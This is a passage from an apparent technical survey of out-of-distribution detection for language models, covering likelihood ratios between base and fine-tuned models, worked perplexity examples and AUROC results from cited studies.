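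Low complexity thus raises the likelihood of text as well as images. A language model can predict a repeated phrase from the earlier copy, much as an image model predicts a pixel in a flat area from its neighbours. Suppose 20 tokens each have a probability of 1/50 when they first appear and 1/2 when they appear again. The perplexity is 50 for the first copy but 10 for both together. Averaging over tokens doesn't prevent this. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition against such detectors.

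### The ratio of a base model to its fine-tuned version

Dividing by the likelihood of a second model can help with text, as it did with images. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted the background model of Ren and colleagues to requests for a digital assistant. They trained the second model on sentences in which they had replaced random words.

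Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a second model that many developers already have. A large language model trained on general text, the base model, serves as the starting point for a version fine-tuned on one kind of text. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

and a high value suggests unfamiliar text. For example, suppose a model fine-tuned on contracts gives a new contract a perplexity of 9 and a recipe 8, while the base model gives them 15 and 6. Perplexity under the fine-tuned model makes the recipe look slightly more ordinary. But fine-tuning lowered the contract's perplexity and raised the recipe's, so the ratio identifies the recipe as unfamiliar. If both texts have 100 tokens, log S is about −51 for the contract and 29 for the recipe.

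The next table gives AUROC results with the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Voice-assistant requests | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 categories | Requests outside them | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
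| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row overstates how well the ratio works. Raw likelihood falls with every extra token, and the newsgroup posts are much longer than the reviews. A post of 300 tokens with a perplexity of 10 has a log-likelihood of −691 nats, while 20 tokens of near-gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 have a log-likelihood of −138 nats. Zhang and colleagues recognise that length causes this failure. Perplexity averages over tokens, which would remove much of the effect, but their main tables don't include it for comparison.

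The second and third rows are more informative because their texts are all short requests that differ mainly in meaning. The ratio improved detection in both. For the 150 categories, however, a method that also used the category labels reached 0.982.

The ratio did worse than raw likelihood on text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings. Zhang and colleagues explain that using the base model assumes unfamiliar text is still natural language. Like the fine-tuned model, the base model assigns low probability to misspelled words, so dividing by the fine-tuned likelihood cancels much of the evidence. For the same reason, the ratio would probably detect poorly the unreadable strings that perplexity filters catch.

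Short questions were also difficult. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.130 when the unfamiliar questions came from BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions. When the researchers let the fine-tuned model answer and computed the ratio for the answer instead, the AUROC rose to 0.614. Of the four versions they tried, only this one stayed above 0.5 in all six tests in their main comparison. However, the model must generate an answer before the system can decide whether to reject the question.

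A detector may not need a likelihood when the two kinds of text differ greatly. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how far a text's internal representation in a pretrained language model lies from those of familiar texts. This distance also separated newsgroup posts from short film reviews with an AUROC of 1.000, without fine-tuning the model.
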